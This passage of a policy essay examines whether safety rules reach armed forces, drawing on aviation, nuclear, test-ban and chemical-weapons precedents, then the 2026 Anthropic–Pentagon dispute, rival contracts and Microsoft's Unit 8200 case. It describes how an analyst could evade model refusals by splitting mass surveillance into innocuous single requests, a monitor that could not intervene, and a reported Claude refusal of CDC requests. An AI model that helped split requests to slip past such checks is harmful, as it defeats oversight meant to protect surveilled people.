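Now suppose an intelligence agency borrows the drones instead, to follow two people it suspects of planning to bomb the station. The AI Act doesn't apply because the purpose is national security, even though the cameras, software and passengers are the same. The agency could use live face matching without needing one of the exceptions that the police need. If it ordered the railway company to supply footage from the company's cameras, the reasoning of the 2020 rulings suggests that EU privacy law would govern the company's part in the operation. If the agency used only its own pictures, that law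 would probably not apply.

The agency might then keep the drones at the station for a year in case other suspects appeared. By that time it would be guarding against a general and permanent danger, which the Court classes as public security. The exemption should lapse, but neither the Court nor the Act sets a date for this, and the agency itself would be the first to judge whether it had lapsed.

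Passengers probably would not know which organisation was flying the drones or why, and regulators might not either. Besliu found that no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to AI from European Defence Fund projects after they end. These projects include FaRADAI, an €18 million effort to develop AI for military settings where data is scarce. One participant, the German company Hensoldt, told Besliu that its military sensors had not gone into civilian use, but did not explain what internal controls would keep its military and civilian work separate.

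## Whether safety rules reached militaries in aviation, nuclear power and chemicals

Lawmakers exempted armed forces from civilian safety rules long before anyone drafted an AI law. Aviation, nuclear power, nuclear testing and chemicals provide decades of evidence about what armed forces then did. Armed forces showed some restraint in all four cases, but a researcher looking for failures could have chosen others. These cases can therefore suggest how safety rules come to affect armed forces, but not how often they do.

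### Military aircraft and "due regard"

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind the common rules of civil aviation, excludes "state aircraft", meaning those used in military, customs and police services (Article 3, text published by PacLII). The article still requires state aircraft to have permission to fly over another country or land there. It also requires governments to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their own state aircraft.

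"Due regard" has no standard definition, according to SKYbrary's *Due Regard*, an aviation safety reference, so each government decides what it requires. The Pentagon's instruction on international airspace requires a military crew that leaves the civil traffic system to fly in weather clear enough to see other aircraft, carry radar that can detect them, stay in contact with a radar station that is watching the area, or keep out of controlled airspace.

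Militaries have their own reason to follow aviation safety rules, because a collision kills their crews too, but governments have still made risky exceptions for them. On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position through the system that civil aircraft must use there, and US rules let military aircraft switch the broadcast off for sensitive missions. Another problem was that the helicopter route passed dangerously close to the landing path.

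In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The next year the members of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, adopted a stricter rule, Article 3 bis, which tells states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It took effect in 1998, after enough members had ratified it.

Armed forces have continued to shoot down airliners. A US warship killed 290 people on an Iranian flight in 1988, a Russian-made missile killed 298 over Ukraine in 2014, and Iranian air defences killed 176 near Tehran in 2020. ICAO's governing council found only in May 2025 that Russia had broken the convention in the 2014 case. The American and Iranian governments both said their crews had mistaken an airliner for a military threat. A ban on attacking airliners does little to prevent such mistakes, though better identification of aircraft might.

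### Three kinds of military nuclear site

In the United States, any "person" who runs a nuclear reactor needs a federal licence, but the law's definition of "person" excludes the Energy Department and its contractors. The president can also exempt the Defense Department's reactors (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025, *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues the licences, oversees 94 commercial power reactors. The navy, the army and the nuclear weapons plants all operated outside that system, with very different results.

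The navy has the best record. At the end of 2024 it operated 97 reactors and had more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience, according to Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), the official handbook of the organisation that runs them. The programme reports that it has never had a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed anyone's health. All its activities release about as much long-lived gamma radioactivity each year as one typical commercial reactor. From 1968 it kept each worker's radiation dose below 5 rem a year, a limit that the federal government adopted only in 1994.

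These figures are the programme's own and come from a handbook that also promotes it, although the handbook cites Environmental Protection Agency surveys that found no discernible effect on the environment. The programme also defines a reactor accident narrowly. The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, and the most widely accepted explanation includes a reactor shutdown that left it without the power to surface.

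One office controls the navy's reactors from design to disposal. It trains every operator, and its head, Admiral William Houston, told senators that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026). A December 2025 statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, keeps the executive order that gives the office its powers in force "until changed by law". A president therefore cannot weaken the office just by issuing a new order.

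The navy also needed public acceptance. According to its handbook, the programme recognised from the beginning that people at home and abroad would accept nuclear ships only if they were environmentally safe. The ships now visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries, and a host government that lost confidence could turn them away. Although the programme didn't need a licence, it publishes annual environmental reports and, according to its covering letter, sent its safety reports for 2017 to the chairman of the civilian regulator.

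The army ran eight reactors between 1957 and 1976, mostly to power remote bases, under less demanding oversight. For each one, the operator sent a hazard report to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both regulated and promoted nuclear power. The commission reviewed the report internally and gave its approval without telling the public. In January 1961 one of these reactors, SL-1 in Idaho, exploded and killed its three operators. In August 1985 a Soviet submarine's reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok and killed ten people. Neither military discipline nor the use of reactors on ships is therefore enough to explain the US Navy's record.

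### Weapons plants and their adviser

The plants that made American nuclear weapons did much worse. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a Library of Congress history (Offenhauer 2009), traces the difference to 1954, when Congress required licences for commercial nuclear facilities but not for defence ones. Licensing forced the Atomic Energy Commission to write clear standards, hire inspectors and let the public demand hearings. None of this applied to the weapons plants, whose contractors treated safety orders as goals "to be met over time". The commission seldom punished them because it needed the weapons.

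In 1948 an advisory panel warned that storing radioactive waste in tanks and burial grounds, if continued for decades, "presents the gravest of problems". The practice did continue for decades, and the Hanford site in Washington State ended up with about 56 million gallons of waste in 177 underground tanks.

In 1974 Congress gave commercial reactors an independent regulator but left a single agency to both run the weapons plants and keep them safe. It returned to the problem only after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and a series of revelations about contamination at the plants, creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988. The board can only advise, because opponents of full regulation warned of "unilateral disarmament". The energy secretary must respond to its recommendations but may reject them. DNFSB's *Our Mission and History* describes the secretary as still both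 "operator and regulator" of the plants.

This compromise worked fairly well for a time. Energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in the board's first two decades, according to Offenhauer, who wrote the history under an agreement with the board. The department later rejected a 2019 recommendation on the tritium facilities at Savannah River in South Carolina. GAO, the audit office of Congress, cites assessments from 2018 that found the board's own management dysfunctional.

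The board has since become much weaker. It oversees about 100 facilities and should have five members, but it lost its quorum in January 2025 (American Nuclear Society, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, 2025). By October only one member was left (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose its power to issue formal safety recommendations in January 2026, after a year without a quorum, unless the government appointed new members.

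The Energy Department then began to withhold information. In an April 2026 letter to the energy secretary, DNFSB (2026) objected to the department's claim, made in a memorandum, that the secretary could deny the board access to anything outside its jurisdiction and could alone decide the limits of that jurisdiction. By law the board must have "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. In July DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, and called the access problems the most significant in the board's history. The board had been unable to review the electrical testers that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas uses to protect nuclear explosives from stray current.

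The department justified some refusals by saying, for example, that a meeting was internal or mostly concerned non-nuclear buildings. Some of these reasons may be valid, but the board cannot check them without seeing the material, and it has no power to stop work at a plant in the meantime. The board, an outside adviser with legal rights of access, still depended on the cooperation of the department it was supposed to oversee.

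In nuclear power, military practice has also shaped civilian safety rules. Early commercial reactors relied heavily on engineers from the naval programme, and the Atomic Energy Commission followed the navy's example when it put commercial safety standards in writing. In May 2025, the president ordered the civilian regulator to speed up its review of reactor designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested, and to examine only the remaining risks. This saves time if the departments' tests are good, but if they are poor, an exemption meant for the state will have lowered the standard for civilian reactors.

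### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

Above-ground nuclear tests contaminated people who had nothing to do with them. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of its 23 crew died that September. A few years later, researchers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that settles in bones and teeth. No civilian regulator had authority over the tests, so people concerned about them had to act through politics.

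The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country. Reducing fallout was only part of the reason for the treaty. When President Kennedy presented it on television, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, he named four benefits: lower tension with the Soviet Union, less fallout, fewer new nuclear powers and a slower arms race.

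Which tests the treaty banned also depended on what each side could detect. Aircraft and monitoring stations could detect an atmospheric test from far away, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, and the two superpowers could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

The treaty bound armed forces, and the three countries that signed it stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China did not join, and France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States kept testing underground until 1992, mainly in Nevada, and more than 800 of its 1,054 tests were underground. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Nevada site is now one of those where the safety board has trouble getting information.

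Offenhauer writes that public concern about fallout subsided after the ban and commercial nuclear power became the main target of distrust. The treaty removed the danger from fallout, which people could measure in their children's teeth, and this removed much of the pressure for a complete ban. Armed forces could keep developing new warheads where the public didn't notice.

### Inspecting civilian factories to enforce a military ban

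The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993 and in force since 1997, has no military exemption. It prohibits states from developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons. It restrains soldiers more than police, since governments may use tear gas against rioters but not as a method of warfare.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as one unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and dyes, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. A factory that makes more than one tonne of it a year must declare its production. If the factory makes more than ten tonnes, international inspectors can visit and compare its output, stocks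 and sales, and the company has to explain where any missing tonnes went.

By July 2023, the states that had declared chemical weapons had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of them. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a rule making armed forces give up something they already had. But Syria's forces continued to carry out chemical attacks after it joined the treaty in 2013. Some used chlorine, which the treaty's lists leave out because it is so common in water treatment and industry. Any member can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first twenty-five years.

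Armies may have accepted the ban on chemical weapons partly because they did not value them much. Troops with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, and the wind can blow the gas back over the side that released it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the restraint came from inspection and how much from the military's lack of interest in the weapons.

### Features that went with restraint

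The table compares the cases on five features that might explain why armed forces accepted limits. Several of the entries are matters of judgment.

| Case | Shared space | Visible harm to the state's own public | Suppliers in common with civilians | Internal safety authority | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military flying | Yes | Yes, after crashes | Partly | Yes | Few |
| US naval reactors | Yes, in ports | Feared more than seen | Yes | Strong | Environmental monitoring |
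| US weapons plants | Little | Hidden for decades | Yes | Weak | Advice since 1989 |
| Atmospheric tests | Yes | Yes | Few | Weak | Detection from a distance |
| Chemical weapons | Little | Little | Yes | Varied | Inspection of factories and stockpiles |

Shared suppliers alone did little to carry civilian safety rules into military programs. Westinghouse worked on reactors for both the navy and the first American commercial plant, and engineers moved between military and civilian projects. Yet the licensing rules for commercial reactors did not bring similar safety improvements to the weapons plants. This gives reason to doubt that civilian AI rules will reach armed forces just because military and civilian customers buy from the same companies. In chemicals, the shared supply chain mattered because a treaty subjected it to inspection. Similarly, the EU's 2020 privacy rulings gave courts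 a way to constrain the companies that supply intelligence agencies with data.

Visible harm did more to start restraint than to sustain it. It helped produce the test ban and Article 3 bis, and revelations about contamination led Congress to create the safety board. But governments then dealt with the part of the problem people had noticed. Secrecy delayed pressure on the weapons plants for more than thirty years.

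The navy's internal authority was probably the most effective at preventing accidents. It controlled the design, the suppliers and the operators, and the navy would lose ports and submarines if the authority failed. The authority did not limit what the navy used the submarines for. Each of the navy's four guided-missile submarines can carry up to 154 missiles, and reactor safety makes them more dependable as weapons.

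Another, less encouraging explanation for all these cases is that armed forces accepted limits that took away little they valued. The nuclear powers could still test underground, the navy kept its reactors, and armies gave up a weapon of doubtful use. A limit on something commanders consider decisive would be a harder test of whether armed forces accept limits.

### How far the comparison fits AI

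*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) treats nuclear arms control as the main model for military AI but points out three differences. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical facilities, while AI is digital. AI also changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate. Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention on civil aviation took fourteen years to come into force, and several generations of AI models could be released and replaced in that time.

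Nuclear inspectors could also measure physical things. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missile but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Chemical inspectors can similarly check a factory's records against its tanks. But an AI model's weights can be copied without anything going missing, so an inspector who found the original in its proper place still wouldn't know whether an air base had a second copy. Some proposals for checking AI agreements focus on chips because they are easier to count than software.

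It is also harder to infer the purpose of an AI model than that of a chemical stockpile. Ten tonnes of thiodiglycol at a company that makes a little ink would look suspicious, because the quantity is some evidence of intent. A hospital and an intelligence agency could run identical copies of a model, and nothing about the model would show which of them used it to choose targets. Biological weapons may be a closer precedent. The 1972 treaty on them still has no formal inspection system. Fujimoto and Benz attribute the lack of inspections to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the many peaceful uses of the same technology. All three also apply to AI. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty.

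The public pressure that helped end atmospheric nuclear tests may also be weaker for AI. When a targeting system misidentifies someone, the victim usually lives in another country, and people under secret surveillance at home may never find out. Cyberattacks are more like fallout because they can spread beyond their target. The American and British governments attribute the 2017 NotPetya malware to Russian military intelligence. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia, but no treaty followed.

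The navy's example is easier to imitate, since a defence ministry doesn't need another country's consent to set up a strong safety office. Such an office could test each system under realistic conditions, train the people who use it and withdraw it after a serious failure. It would need to keep its authority under pressure to deploy quickly, as the naval office has. The navy controls its reactors from design to disposal, but a ministry that buys a commercial model may know little about how the company trained it. The ministry would therefore need contract terms that gave its testers access to the model and notice of every change.

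## Whether a company can limit a military customer

No law requires an army to accept a supplier's safety limits, but a company can make them a condition of sale. Anthropic did so with the Pentagon, and the two ended up in court. The fullest public account of the dispute is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

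### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own edition, Claude Gov, which ran on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, but the surveillance ban did not protect people in other countries.

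In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with the Pentagon's Emil Michael from December until early March. Amodei defended the limits by citing Claude's unreliability in weapons and the gaps in surveillance law. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

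Michael's best practical complaint concerns a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer under attack cannot wait for the company to answer. Michael later described the offer as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought such a role beyond the usage policy itself.

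Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

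### The sanctions

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude even for payroll. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this ban.

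The formal designations followed in the first days of March, under two laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, one is a narrow statute that protects the Pentagon's supply chain, and the other is a 2018 act that covers purchasing across the federal government. Disputes under the two laws go to different courts, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one case in San Francisco and another in Washington. Anthropic (2026) told the Washington court that it did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March, more than two weeks after Hegseth made it.

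In a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, Michael gave the government's whole rationale for the designation that Lin reviewed. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, criticised the Pentagon in the press and questioned the use of Claude in the Maduro operation. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

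The designations had less legal effect than Hegseth's announcement suggested. Justice Department lawyers said in the San Francisco case that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But more than a hundred business customers had already contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the sanctions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they stood.

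### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the sanctions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. Her main ground was freedom of speech. A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

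Much of the evidence came from the government's own statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and ideology when he announced the designation, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's conduct in the press as a reason for distrust. The two limits had been in force for years, but no one at the Pentagon recorded a supply-chain concern until after the negotiations became public.

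Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without public comment. Lin pointed to one of their own filings, which said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. She reasoned that if this was the real worry, signing the contract would not have removed it.

US courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it is managing its contractors than when it is governing the public. Lin held that the Pentagon could not claim this extra freedom, because a ban on unrelated business between private companies is not a purchasing decision. She found that the sanctions would have been unlawful even under the more lenient test.

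She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to a hearing. Officials should have told the company about their concerns and let it respond before they acted. Michael had misunderstood the technology, and Anthropic could have explained that it cannot reach a model already running on Pentagon systems. The government stopped disputing this point during the case.

The designation also failed under the statute. The narrower law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert attacks, not a supplier who openly refuses a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth never explained to Congress why milder measures would not work. The under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating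 the contract.

Lin's order protects a company from punishment but does not require the Pentagon to accept the company's limits. The Pentagon can still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and choose any supplier it likes. The ruling also did not affect the designation under the 2018 act. Michael said publicly in early September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

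### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April three of its judges refused to suspend the second designation while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

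On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length and shows that the ruling depended heavily on the wording of the 2018 act. The older law refers to an adversary, but the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what the company does and requires no bad motive.

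On this reading, Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. The majority noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it has no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that Anthropic shapes every new version and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. Katsas described the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

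The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It found that any failure to give notice was harmless, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and did not change Hegseth's mind. It also found that Hegseth did not have to examine every possible use of Claude before cutting off Anthropic entirely. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

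Both courts can be right about the statutes, since the definitions differ. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts' findings on motive are much harder to reconcile, because both looked at the same few weeks of conduct, and one found retaliation and the other a commercial disagreement.

The majority's point about new versions has merit, because an army that relies on a model needs updates that only the developer can supply. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before installing it, and Lin found no evidence that these tests would miss a planted fault. In one known case, in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the military edition, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

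The majority's reasoning is also hard to limit to Anthropic. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so they all "manipulate" their products in the majority's sense. Anthropic differed in refusing to sign the clause. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made this objection in dissent, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. She argued that "manipulate" appears alongside words such as "sabotage" and should similarly imply deliberate, deceptive subversion. She did not think Congress meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes.

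### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations get (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

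The case was still open in mid-November, with no settlement on its docket. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction, but the appeals court in San Francisco paused that appeal until the Washington case ends (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). For now, a developer that refuses a Pentagon contract term risks losing its place in the military supply chain as well as the contract.

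### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It published part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". Under the contract, the models will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, so it could loosen the limit without asking OpenAI.

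A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI added a clause barring its models from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The clause also covers tracking people with personal data bought from brokers, which was one of Amodei's main worries. This is a real restriction, but the word "intentionally" could still allow surveillance that targets someone else and also picks up Americans.

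OpenAI argued that it could enforce its terms better than Anthropic could. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment, that it would keep control of its safety software, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved. In a memo to Anthropic employees, Amodei called the promised safety software "safety theater". Outsiders can't settle the argument because the work is classified.

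xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems before Anthropic's deadline, but the wording of its contract is not public. Google followed in April 2026. According to The Information, a technology news site, its contract says the models should not serve domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The same contract reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and obliges it to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. A limit of that kind records what the two sides intend, but Google could do little if the Pentagon took a different view of what oversight is appropriate.

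The Pentagon therefore got the clause it wanted from three of Anthropic's closest competitors in about two months, and by September it had moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Anthropic's refusal delayed and inconvenienced the military somewhat, but there is no sign that it prevented either of the two uses. It may have had an indirect effect, because OpenAI might not have asked for a surveillance clause if the dispute had stayed private.

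### Google's weapons pledge

Google had a similar dispute in 2018, when thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone video. The company let the contract expire and published AI principles that listed things it would not build, including weapons, and surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms.

After Google left Maven, other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work, and Maven grew into the targeting system that the Pentagon uses today. The pledge kept Google's engineers out of weapons work for some years but had little visible effect on what the military could buy.

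On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not rule out any particular product. No customer or court could enforce the original pledge, so the company could withdraw it by editing a web page. Google signed the Pentagon contract fourteen months after removing the list.

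### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance unit

Microsoft cut off a military customer that was already using its services. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

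A few months before the Guardian's report, Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and found no evidence of misuse. It acknowledged then that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the report, it hired outside lawyers for a second review. The review relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as how much storage the Israeli defence ministry used in the Netherlands, and did not include the customer's files, which Microsoft considered private. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report. On 25 September Microsoft said it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

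By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings elsewhere. The Guardian reported that the unit had transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, but Amazon did not confirm this. The data's present location is not publicly known. Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military continued.

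Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft was able to enforce its terms, because the data was on its own computers and it controlled the accounts. But it learned of the problem from journalists, and the customer had ample time to leave in the seven weeks between the article and the shutdown. The surveillance probably became less convenient for a while, but nothing suggests that it stopped.

### What a supplier can enforce

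How much a developer can enforce depends mainly on whose computers run the model. Suppose an analyst wants to build profiles of 10,000 citizens from their location records, purchases and messages. If the developer hosts the model, the analyst's requests pass through its servers. The developer's software can look for suspicious patterns across the requests, block some of them and alert an employee, who can suspend the account.

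If the model runs on the government's own classified network, the developer sees none of this and has to rely on what it trained the model to refuse. Such refusals are a poor defence against surveillance, because the analyst can ask about one person at a time and each request will look like ordinary investigative work. Only someone who could see all 10,000 requests would notice that they amount to mass surveillance.

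Claude Gov was close to this second arrangement. The commercial edition of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The government edition had a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores. Lin found that Anthropic also could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it was in use. The two limits were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no direct way to know whether the Pentagon kept them. A government inspector with permission to read the risk scores could still find them useful.

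A customer that holds the model's weights and can retrain them is even less constrained, because it can also remove the model's refusals. The supplier can then only sue, which helps little if the evidence is secret, or use its control over the next version.

The D.C. Circuit's majority treated that last source of influence as a security risk. A developer that cannot see or control how the military uses its model will find its limits hard to enforce, but one that can gives the Pentagon a better argument that the company could interfere with an operation. OpenAI's arrangement seems more exposed to this argument than Anthropic's was, since OpenAI says it controls safety software that runs while the Pentagon is using its models. The Pentagon accepted this from a company that had signed the "all lawful purposes" clause, which suggests that the Pentagon cared more about who has the final say than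 about technical access.

### Principles for government editions

Several developers publish the principles on which they train their models, but these may not apply to every customer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers only its mainline, general-access models. Anthropic says it also trains some models for specialised uses that do not fully fit the constitution. It does not name Claude Gov, its edition for national-security users, but that is an obvious candidate.

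OpenAI's Model Spec has a wider scope on paper. It lists mass surveillance among the harms that the company's models should never facilitate, and presents this as a principle for all deployments. But the published parts of the Pentagon contract do not incorporate the Model Spec, and nobody outside the classified network can test whether the military's version of the models follows it.

A developer could partly close this gap without revealing secrets. It could publish which of its principles apply to government editions, and which categories of request those editions are trained to accept but the public model would refuse. Court filings have already revealed about that much for Claude Gov, with no obvious harm to security.

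### When a limit holds

A company's limit is more likely to hold if the customer has few other suppliers, if those suppliers refuse the same thing, if the law protects the company from punishment, and if the company can see how the customer uses the product. None of the four cases met all four conditions.

| Case | Few substitutes | Joint refusal | Legal protection | Visibility of use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
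| Google and Maven, 2018 | No | No | Not tested | Some, through its own staff | Google left and the project continued |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | No | No | Not tested | Little until journalists reported it | Microsoft cut services and the data reportedly moved |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Briefly | No | Courts disagree | None | The Pentagon changed suppliers |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | No | No | Not tested | Some, by OpenAI's account | Unknown |

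Anthropic had the strongest bargaining position of the four because the Pentagon relied on Claude alone for its classified work when the dispute began. Anthropic lost this advantage once competitors signed, and Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had other suppliers.

Joint refusal was the condition most clearly missing. Some employees wanted it, and a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but they did so in a personal capacity while their employers sold to the Pentagon. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel the companies under the Defense Production Act.

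Even if AI companies share the same concerns about military use, they have reasons not to jointly insist on limits. Each gains by signing a contract while the others refuse, and competitors who agree on what terms to offer a customer may break competition law. A statute that set the same limits for every supplier would remove both problems. It would also answer the objection that private companies should not decide what an army may do.

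## Whether governments bind their own forces and agencies

Most limits on American military AI are instructions that the executive branch has given itself. They apply even inside classified programmes that no supplier or foreign regulator can see, and some have been stricter than civilian law. But the officials who issue them can withdraw them, as the White House did with one important set in June 2026. Congress could pass limits into law that a president could not remove alone, and a Senate committee proposed some that same month.

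### The Pentagon's weapons directive

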